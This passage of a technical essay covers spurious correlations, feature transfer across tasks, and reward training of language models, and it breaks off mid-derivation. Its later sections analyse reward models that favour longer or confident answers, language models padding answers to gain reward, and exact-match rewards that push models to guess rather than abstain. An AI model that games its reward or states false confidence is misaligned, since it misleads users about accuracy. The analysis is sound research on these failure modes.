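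A defender of accuracy can answer that the satellite and camera-trap shifts are real, and that if the line usually holds under such shifts, harmful reversals may be rare. Salaudeen and his colleagues advise preferring benchmarks where the line breaks, according to Stanford HAI's account of their work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A researcher who used only those benchmarks would be sure to find that accuracy is not enough. It seems more sensible to choose the benchmark most like the problem at hand, as Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun recommend in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), which found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another.

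The average over a test set may also hide subsets where the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted test data for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. They searched using some of the models and checked the results on others. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

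| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Abusive comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, one of two hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was 0.86 across all the shifted chest X-rays but −0.60 within the reversed subset, so the high overall figure must have come from the other 23% of the scans. Certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs were more common in the reversed subset (68%) than in the whole set (61%).

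A search for reversed subsets will tend to find some, so the controls matter. In random subsets the correlation stayed strongly positive, and among the examples that models most often got wrong there was almost none. The reversal was weaker but still present when the search and the check used different families of network. But these controls don't prove that spurious features are the cause. If a picture has the wrong label, better models will disagree with that label more often, which produces the same pattern. Wrong labels can hardly explain 77% of the chest X-rays, though a difference between hospitals in what counts as a finding might explain part of it. Salaudeen and colleagues described the positive correlation as "often an artifact" of averaging in the first version of the paper, but in the published version they say only that it can be an artifact, which their evidence supports better.

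They also discuss the opposing view that a correlation which holds on average isn't spurious. This is right for a developer who will use the model on the whole mix and cares only about the total number of errors, but it doesn't help patients in the subset where the correlation is reversed.

### More data from more places

The defence of accuracy relies on the variety of the training data as well as its size, and variety does weaken some shortcuts. Suppose eight more hospitals join A and B, using the same two marks but printing them at random. In the pooled data, the mark now matches the diagnosis for $(2\times 90+8\times 50)/10=58\%$ of patients. The lungs indicate the correct diagnosis for 80%, so training for accuracy favours them even if nobody has noticed the mark.

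Adding more hospitals doesn't expose a shortcut that they all share. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the drain might match that diagnosis for 85% of patients at all ten hospitals, and adding ten more would leave the figure at 85%. A rule that looks for the drain would pass a test at any new hospital, and the points would lie on a line. But it would miss every patient with an untreated collapsed lung, and those patients most need the software.

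Extra sources can even create a shortcut, as happened when Zech and colleagues pooled two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia.

The best current argument for scale is the performance of models trained on today's largest training sets, which contain images and captions from across the web. According to *New frontiers in artificial intelligence for biodiversity research and conservation* (2025), a general-purpose model can recognise animals from a description of their features, and some models with no training on a task match models trained for it. Beery (2026), an ecologist and computer scientist writing in *Daedalus*, considers it feasible to monitor rare species across whole continents, which once seemed intractable, but her own work includes human oversight to catch errors.

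When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models on the reversed subsets without further training, those with higher accuracy on the familiar data were also more accurate on the subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. The models had not trained specifically on either set, so neither was "familiar" in the usual sense. The models may also have seen both sets, since many of the datasets are public.

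*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the same suspicion about CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions. CLIP does so well on the standard benchmarks that they no longer challenge it, possibly because its training data included them. The result suggests that large models don't share the particular failures of smaller ones, but it can't show that they have no failures of their own. Pedersen and colleagues found hints of chest drains in MedCLIP's features, which is a reason to keep looking for such failures.

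### Where each side is right

ERM is a sound default when average accuracy is the goal and a shift changes how inputs look but mostly preserves the links between useful features and labels. Training on varied data also helps ERM handle any shortcut that differs between the sources. Special objectives are worth considering when a feature's link to the label is likely to weaken sharply or reverse, and the training data contain environments or groups where it already does.

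Even when a test includes spurious features, the gain from specialised methods may be modest. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted spurious links in clinical data and flipped them in the test. ERM did worse than chance when the link was extreme. The specialised methods improved on it significantly only in that case, and they still fell well short of a model trained on data without the planted link. The objection that benchmarks don't test spurious features therefore weakens the evidence for ERM but provides little evidence for the alternatives.

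A labelled sample from where the model will be used would do more to settle the choice than either argument. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray regard testing on such data as the only true evaluation for a given use. The sample would also solve the problem of choosing settings, which kept IRM from helping on Coloured MNIST. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the easiest approach for anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would be to label a few, and a developer who has labelled them can also train on them.

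## Features that serve new tasks

To label a sample from the setting where people will use a model, the developer must know what the labels should be. But people often reuse networks for tasks that nobody had in mind during training.

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia, using a mask to penalise sensitivity to anything outside the lungs, which is sensible for that task. Later, the hospital wants to detect enlarged hearts, so it fits a simple classifier to the network's frozen features. Because the penalty made the network insensitive to the heart, those features contain little information that the new classifier can use.

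Under distribution shift the task stays the same, so people can judge which features are relevant to it. They can't do this for a task that nobody has chosen yet, and an objective that discards features irrelevant to the current task may discard the ones that the next task needs.

### Accuracy as a guide to transfer

An early large study suggested that accuracy was a good enough goal here too. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet, with accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. They tested each network on 12 other datasets, including images of food, birds, aircraft and textures. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99 with fixed features and 0.96 with fine-tuning.

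The correlation of 0.99 depended on retraining every network with the same settings. With networks that other people had published, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. The difference came from four training choices, including dropout and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the right class. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their effect on fixed-feature transfer was about as large as the gap between the worst and the best of the 16 networks. The effect was much smaller after fine-tuning.

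The correlation of 0.99 therefore applies when a developer changes the architecture but keeps the same objective. It doesn't show that every change that raises ImageNet accuracy also improves the features. Some of the benefit didn't come from the features learned on ImageNet. On a dataset of 196 kinds of car, one of the best architectures reached 93.3% when fine-tuned from ImageNet and 92.7% when trained from scratch.

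### What stricter losses throw away

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) made the opposite comparison in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, keeping the architecture fixed (ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network) and varying the objective. They trained eight networks with each of nine objectives, all rewarding correct ImageNet labels. The table shows six of these objectives. The "Cars" and "Pets" columns give the accuracy of a linear classifier on fixed features, and the last column gives the average over eight datasets after fine-tuning.

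| Objective | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars | Pets | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Dropout before the last layer | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| Penalty on large outputs | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
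| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, cosine softmax scored 0.9 points higher on ImageNet but nearly 24 points lower on Cars. After fine-tuning, both scored 91.3% on Cars. Most of the remaining difference in the fine-tuned averages came from a single dataset of scenes.

The third column helps to explain the losses. For two images, take the list of numbers that each produces just before the network's last layer, and let their distance be one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists. Class separation is

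$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all classes. With ordinary cross-entropy, two images of the same class are on average 65% as far apart as any two images. With cosine softmax the figure is 36%, and with squared error 16%.

This collapse of variation within a class suits ImageNet, whose labels don't distinguish one sports car from another. The Cars dataset, however, labels different models of car separately, and a linear classifier can hardly separate two models of sports car if the network gives them nearly the same features.

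In cosine softmax, the temperature controls how tightly the features of a class must cluster. The score for a class is the cosine between the image's features and a direction for that class, divided by the temperature, which is a constant. If the cosine is zero for 999 wrong classes, the right class needs a score of about 9.1 to get a probability of 90%. At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine of 0.09 is enough, so the features can point up to about 85° away from the class direction. At 0.08, the cosine has to be 0.73, so the features of every image in the class must lie within about 43° of that direction.

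Kornblith and colleagues trained networks at eight temperatures and found the pattern that this predicts.

| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.475 | 51.8% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.634 | 38.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

Increases up to about 0.04 improve ImageNet accuracy but make the features less useful for new tasks. Beyond that, accuracy stops rising while the features keep getting worse for new tasks, so a developer who measured only ImageNet accuracy would have no reason to prefer 0.04 to 0.08.

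Features with more class separation are better for one purpose, relearning the original classes. When the researchers refitted the last layer on 40,000 ImageNet pictures, the features from ordinary cross-entropy did worst. This also explains why most of the stricter losses barely reduce accuracy on Pets. Of the 37 cat and dog breeds in Pets, 25 are ImageNet classes, and an ImageNet classifier scores 71.2% without retraining when its predictions are mapped to those breeds. Some extra class separation is therefore useful when a developer expects the next task to reuse the old classes.

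The choice of objective mattered little after fine-tuning because it mainly affected the last third of the network, which fine-tuning changes substantially anyway. The earlier layers were similar whatever the objective. The experiments were limited to moderately large networks trained on 1,000 classes, and Kornblith and colleagues note that a dataset with more detailed labels might reduce the conflict.

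Collapse also helps a network detect inputs that belong to none of its classes, because tight clusters leave more empty space between them. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of one network in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. Layers with more collapse tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs (a correlation of 0.77) and worse at transfer (−0.60).

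Their remedy gives the two jobs to different layers. An encoder produces features for new tasks, and a further block of layers, fixed so as to push classes apart, feeds the original classifier. To stop the encoder from collapsing, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\neq n}\|\bar z_n-\bar z_i\|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is cross-entropy, $\bar z_n$ is the encoder's output for image $n$ in a batch of $N$, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The second term looks at each image's nearest neighbour. If that neighbour moves from a distance of 0.1 to 0.01, the image's penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, so the encoder has to keep even images of the same class apart. Harun and colleagues report that the combined network does well at both jobs.

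### Robust networks as starting points

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand the worst small change to each input. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that it improved transfer on 12 datasets, five of which are in the table. This is unexpected given the evidence so far, because adversarial training also discards features and lowers ImageNet accuracy.

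| Dataset | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

With fixed features, the robust networks had a higher average on each of the 12 datasets, though the difference was less than a quarter of a point on three. After fine-tuning, they were ahead on nine, usually by a point or less.

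The 21-point gain on CIFAR-100 probably overstates what a developer should expect. Kornblith and colleagues' networks, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, scored 76.9% on CIFAR-100 with fixed features, compared with 60.1% for Salman and colleagues' standard networks. On Cars, Kornblith and colleagues' networks scored 60.3%, higher than the robust networks' 51.4%. The studies used different set-ups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Salman and colleagues also chose the best limit $\varepsilon$ on the attacker's changes separately for each dataset. They used fresh random seeds for the final scores, so lucky runs during selection didn't inflate them, but a developer would still need several robust networks and some labelled data from the new task to choose $\varepsilon$ the same way.

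Adversarially trained networks transfer better despite being less accurate, which seems odd if accuracy helps transfer. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness both help, and that adversarial training lowers accuracy while raising robustness. To test this, they compared networks of several designs, trained with $\varepsilon = 0$ or $\varepsilon = 3$, on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. Here are two of those designs.

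| Design and training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Larger design, ordinary | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Larger design, robust | 56.8% | 97.3% |
| Smaller design, ordinary | 61.0% | 95.6% |
| Smaller design, robust | 41.0% | 96.0% |

Within each kind of training, the network with the higher ImageNet accuracy transfers better, as in the 2018 study. But the robust version of each design transfers better than the standard version, even though its ImageNet accuracy is 17 to 20 points lower. A plot that mixed networks with different values of $\varepsilon$ would hide both relationships.

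The best $\varepsilon$ was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues explain this with an invented task in which every pixel is 0, except that one pixel is $\delta$ in one of the two classes. An ordinary network's features could separate these classes however small $\delta$ is. A robust network has learned to ignore changes smaller than $\varepsilon$, so it may fail to separate them when $\delta<\varepsilon$. Tasks that depend on fine detail therefore need a small $\varepsilon$.

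The experiment enlarged CIFAR pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide, to the size of ImageNet pictures, which are usually 224 pixels wide. Simple enlargement to that width copies each pixel into a block of 49. Since $\varepsilon$ limits the square root of the summed squares of the changes, distance is measured the same way, and the distance between any two pictures grows by a factor of $\sqrt{49} = 7$. A network can then be insensitive to quite large changes without confusing the classes.

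When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all the datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the relation between $\varepsilon$ and accuracy became nearly the same for every dataset. That fits their explanation, although shrinking also destroys the fine detail that a robust network would have missed. They don't regard the test as conclusive.

A network that transfers well may not stay robust on the new task. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) tested networks on detecting objects and labelling every pixel in pictures damaged by noise, blur, snow and similar effects. With features kept fixed, a network trained on ImageNet with artificially altered pictures lost 16% of its object-detection score to noise, while an ordinary network lost 36%. But when the researchers fine-tuned whole networks for CIFAR-10, the ordinary one withstood damage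 best.

Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned four adversarially trained networks. The network with the smallest $\varepsilon$ was the most robust to damaged ImageNet pictures but lost the largest share of its score on the new tasks. Networks with a larger $\varepsilon$ lost a smaller share, but from a lower starting score. The researchers concluded that adversarial training doesn't help robustness to transfer, but their results are more mixed than that. The experiment does clearly show that a ranking by robustness on ImageNet can reverse on another task.

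### Features that one training run leaves out

Even a loss that doesn't actively collapse classes gives a network no reason to learn more than it needs. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, make this precise. For a set of features $\Phi$ and data distribution $P$, let

$$C_P^*(\Phi)=\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(w^{\top}\Phi(x),\,y)\big]$$

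be the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier with weights $w$ can reach. Adding a feature can never raise this number, because the classifier can give the new feature a weight of zero. If adding it doesn't lower the number either, then the feature is redundant and training has no reason to keep it.

Whether a feature is redundant depends on the other features, the data and the labels. In the pictures that paired a digit with a vehicle, a network that identifies the digit perfectly gains no accuracy from also using the vehicle. But if the next task is to sort vehicles, the network needs the vehicle feature it discarded, and the digit is no help.

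Weight decay can make such losses worse. Zhang and Bottou trained a small network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear classifier to its features for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. A slight weight decay raised accuracy on the first task from 91.4% to 94.9%, but lowered it on the second from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and transferred to CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered transfer accuracy by only 3 points, presumably because separating 100 classes requires most of the features that help with ten.

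The remedy is to train a network several times, changing only the random seed, and join the features from all the runs into one list. Each run finds a sufficient set of features, but not always the same set. In the table, "separately" means one run per network, while "together" means a single run that trains all the networks as one. The last two columns show results for linear classifiers on fixed features. iNaturalist is a collection of species photographs.

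| Networks trained on ImageNet | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s, together | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s, separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

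Ten separate networks match the wide one on ImageNet and beat it by 11 points on iNaturalist with fewer parameters, so size alone can't explain the gain. The two sets of four networks are an even closer comparison because their architectures are identical. When the four trained together, one contributed nearly all of the performance because, once it was reducing the loss, the others had little left to learn. The accuracies of the individual networks differed by as much as 73 points.

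The missing features may not be hard to find. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a network during a single training run with large steps and joined their features. In tests with only one or five examples per new class, the joined features worked about as well as features joined from five separate runs, and much better than those of the best single snapshot. The network had evidently learned useful features during training and then lost them.

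Fine-tuning can remove the extra features. Zhang and Bottou got poor results when they fine-tuned the joined networks as a whole. They got much better results when they fine-tuned each network separately, froze them all, and then trained one classifier on the joined features. This method requires several training runs and produces a model several times as large. A developer can keep part of the gain in a smaller model by training a single network to imitate the outputs of all the others.

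### Training without task labels

The labels of the first task determine which features are redundant, so training without labels is one way to keep more features. Self-supervised methods for images usually create two altered copies of a picture, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and train the network to give both copies similar features. The network could do this by producing the same output for every picture, so the objective needs a second term to keep the features spread out.

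*LeJEPA* (2025), by Balestriero and LeCun, chooses the second term to suit unknown tasks. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) describes the first term as the mean squared difference between the features of the copies, and the second as one that pushes the features towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so LeJEPA projects the features onto random lines and compares each projection with an ordinary bell curve. A theorem guarantees that the cloud is an isotropic Gaussian if its projections onto all lines match that curve.

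*LeJEPA* claims to prove that this shape, and no other, gives the lowest risk on the worst possible new task. Equal spread could help by ensuring that no task incurs an especially large penalty on its classifier's weights. If the features vary ten times less in one direction than in the others, a classifier that needs that direction must give it a weight ten times as large, which makes a penalty on squared weights 100 times as large. In the paper's own tests on more than 60 architectures, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, the method matched the best existing results.

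*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) argues that isotropic features are the wrong goal and that *LeJEPA* doesn't reach it. The proof concerns the worst case over all tasks, but the tasks people set have structure. A developer who will mostly sort objects gains little from features that vary as much with the lighting as with the object. The paper also finds that the second term can be small even when the features are far from an isotropic Gaussian, and that *LeJEPA*'s features are not isotropic. If so, the method's good results aren't evidence for the theory behind it.

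Even without labels, a developer still decides what is irrelevant by choosing the alterations, as with data augmentation. A later classifier of ripe and unripe fruit would suffer if that choice had taught the network to ignore colour. Self-supervised networks also leave out useful features. Zhang and Bottou joined networks trained without labels and, keeping the features fixed, again improved on single networks. With fine-tuning, four joined networks with 2.3 billion parameters reached 85.5% on ImageNet, close to the 85.8% of a single network with 10 billion.

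By 2025, developers were choosing among published networks that differed in objective, data and size at once. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 of them with fixed features on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying species in camera-trap images and animal behaviour in drone footage. The table shows the strongest network from each of five families. The ecology score is an average that mostly weights classes equally, and random guessing scores 9.5.

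| Family | Learns from | ImageNet | Ecology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Images with captions | 88.9% | 43.5 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 86.7% | 41.7 |
| AIMv2 | Predicting successive pieces of images and captions | 86.7% | 36.9 |
| BioCLIP 2 | Images of organisms with their names | 80.0% | 41.7 |
| V-JEPA | Video without labels | 49.0% | 22.9 |

Across all 46 networks, ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in ecology scores. The correlation of 0.99 in the 2018 study corresponds to 98%. The new figure doesn't refute the old one, because Kornblith and colleagues had made all their networks train in the same way and had seen the relationship vanish when they didn't. But a developer who picks a network from a public list is in the second situation. Among networks above 75% on ImageNet, Stevens estimates that the one with the higher ImageNet accuracy is worse on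 ecology about 30% of the time. (The estimate is rough, since it puts one kind of rank correlation into a formula meant for another.)

The table shows no clear advantage to training with or without labels. SigLIP 2, which uses captions, did best, and DINOv2, which uses no labels, came close. BioCLIP 2 matched DINOv2 despite much lower ImageNet accuracy, probably because its training data resemble the test data.

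Large language models first train on a related objective, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge range of text, which supplies its own labels. A feature that is redundant in a recipe may be essential in a legal contract, so such a model plausibly has a reason to keep many features. The small language model that sorted passages by language provides modest evidence for this. A prompt could often make it use the intended feature instead, so it evidently still had both features.

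Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, propose that varied data also increase the loss from relying on shortcuts for any model that predicts probabilities. In their theory, the extra loss grows in proportion to how often a shortcut fails, and beyond some point a stable feature gives a lower loss. They make testable predictions but don't test them on language models. Varied text gives no protection against a shortcut that every source shares, just as adding more hospitals doesn't help if they all share the same shortcut. Developers usually then train these models with rewards, and whether the resulting skills extend to unseen variants of a task is a separate question.

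### Keeping features and choosing among them

Adversarial training improved transfer by removing features, while joining several runs improved it by adding them. These findings are compatible because the features differ in kind. Cosine softmax erases obvious differences between cars only because the ImageNet labels ignore them. Adversarial training with a small $\varepsilon$ erases differences that people can barely see, and few of the tasks people set depend on those. When a task does depend on fine detail, the best $\varepsilon$ is smaller, as it was for most of the datasets Salman and colleagues tried.

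Developers can better judge which features to discard once they know the task. Before then, keeping a feature that seems irrelevant does little harm, and the feature may turn out to be essential. Afterwards, they can look for features that are spurious for the task and train a final classifier that avoids them.

Zhang and Bottou tried this approach on the Camelyon17 slides, where networks that detect tumours equally well at familiar hospitals can perform very differently at a new one. They first collected features, then trained on the slides with either ERM or vREx, an invariance method related to IRM. They chose the settings without data from new hospitals.

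| Starting features | New hospital, ERM | New hospital, vREx |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 66.6% | 69.6% |
| Twenty runs, joined | 76.5% | 76.4% |
| Bonsai | 78.2% | 77.9% |

Bonsai reweights the training examples between runs so that later runs find features that earlier ones missed. With either set of richer features, the choice between ERM and vREx made almost no difference, while the features added 7 to 12 points. Joining twenty runs also cut the standard deviation between repetitions from about 10 points to half a point, so the result no longer depends on one lucky or unlucky run. Invariance objectives may have done worse than expected in earlier comparisons partly because the networks had too few features for the objectives to select from.

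A network that keeps many features will keep some that are shortcuts. The data used to train the final classifier therefore have to include enough cases where those shortcuts fail, as in last-layer retraining.

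## Rewards for language models

Pretraining on varied text gives a large language model features that are useful for many tasks. Developers then train it further to answer questions well, and the objective at this stage is often to raise a reward, which is a score for each complete answer. The score may come from people's preferences or from a check of the final answer. In both cases, training favours any feature of an answer that correlates with a high score, just as training for accuracy favours any feature that predicts the label.

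### What a preference rewards

To collect preferences, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to reproduce these choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the usual loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same and 0.13 when the winner is ahead by 2. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's score as a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began.

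This loss is cross-entropy with the winner of each comparison as the label, and it contains no information about why people preferred the winner. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the comparisons. A reward model that detects only which answer is longer does best by scoring the longer one 0.85 higher, which lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.61. This is true whether people like length itself or longer answers tend to contain more useful facts. The language model can then raise its reward by padding its answers. Any other feature that is more common among the winners also earns reward, unless the features already in use carry the same information.

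Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, cite earlier studies in which reward models often favoured longer answers that were no more helpful. They point out that more comparisons from the same source won't remove this kind of reliance on features such as length, because it comes from the distribution of the data rather than a shortage of examples.

### Pairs that should score equally

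One remedy is to add comparisons in which the spurious feature can't predict the winner. Moya and colleagues use ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in that feature, and choose each winner by a coin flip. In the length example, adding as many ties as there are ordinary comparisons would reduce the longer answer's share of wins from 70% to 60% and the best-fitting score difference from 0.85 to 0.41.

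They tested ties in several settings, three of which appear in the table below. The first used a simple log-linear model, and each answer was a list of 20 numbers, half of them core features and half spurious. The other two used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In one, the model compared hotels whose quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as lobby size, usually matched the quality in training. In the other, the safe answer to a risky request was always the better one, and in training it usually contained more blue diamond emojis.

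The table gives accuracy at picking the better answer, first on new comparisons that resemble the training data and then on comparisons where the spurious features carry no information.

| Setting | Like training, no ties | Like training, all ties | Uninformative, no ties | Uninformative, all ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic numbers | 86.0% | 84.2% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Hotels | 97.8% | 97.9% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
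| Emojis | 96.1% | 92.6% | 71.1% | 84.0% |

Ties do not lower performance in the hotel task, probably because the better hotel is nearly always clear from price, distance and stars. They lower it by 3.5 points in the emoji task, where the model seems less able to recognise the safe answer without the diamonds.

The model also still relied partly on the diamonds. After training with all the ties, its accuracy was 92.6% when the diamonds were helpful, 84.0% when they were uninformative, and 75.5% when the safe answer usually had fewer diamonds. The three tests used the same answers with the diamonds placed differently, so a model that ignored the diamonds would have scored the same on all three.

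These gains come from adding every available tie. Moya and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether fewer would do. If $m$ is the difference between the scores of two tied answers, the tie's loss, averaged over both possible labels, is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. Its slope is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, and its effect grows with the difference. They therefore trained a model without ties, used it to score all the candidate pairs, and kept the pairs with the largest differences. With 500 of the 2,000 ties, this selection gave 92.9% accuracy on hotels with uninformative details, compared with 85.7% for a random selection. The corresponding figures for emojis were 81.3% and 77.5%.

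As with masks for images, someone must first identify the spurious feature, and must also be able to change it without changing the quality of the answer. This is easy with inserted emojis but harder with length, because a complete explanation often needs more words and shortening an answer may remove something useful.

It is hard to reward a model for expressing the right level of confidence. According to the survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who compare answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this preference. Treating a confident answer and a hedged version of it as a tie wouldn't solve the problem, because which version is better depends on how likely the answer is to be right.

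### When guessing pays

For mathematics, programming and many factual questions, a program can check the answer, so developers don't need a reward model. The standard reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward measures accuracy and avoids the bias towards length, but creates a different problem.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where $p$ is 1/365. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

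They propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

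Suppose two models are each certain to get 60 out of 100 questions right and have a 25% chance on each of the other 40. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60 whatever the penalty for errors. The other guesses and gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, on average. Its average score is 70 if errors carry no penalty, so a leaderboard without penalties would rank it first. That average falls to 40 if each error loses 1 point, and to −20 if each loses 3.

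Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric may still have scored "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination (plausible false statements) won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to state a threshold and apply the penalty. A model can then adjust how readily it answers to the stated threshold. Without one, whether a model that often abstains outscores one that rarely does would depend on the penalty used.

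The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that an incentive exists. The paper doesn't test whether new scoring rules would reduce hallucination, and it identifies a separate source of errors in pretraining. A fact such as an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts must be at least roughly the share of them that appeared only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, they would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by abstaining, but pretraining rewards it for imitating its training text, which seldom contains "I don't know".

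Pretraining encourages honest probabilities because its loss is cross-entropy. A reward for correct answers removes that incentive. Suppose that, given the evidence, answer B has a 60% chance of being right and answer C has a 40% chance. A model that gives each answer with those probabilities is right 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), while one that always answers B is right 60% of the time, so training pushes the probability of B towards 100%. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts from 2023 showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

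Newer evidence suggests that the wording of answers is also a poor guide to whether they are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the wrong answers from the models it tested carried no hedge. Hedging was somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But when a question left out essential context, only 5.7% of the attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption about it. These figures are consistent with training that rewards guessing, though they can't show that such training is the cause.

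### Paying for honest confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, a developer can ask for a confidence with every answer and reward its accuracy too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to reason about a question, answer it, and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

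$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

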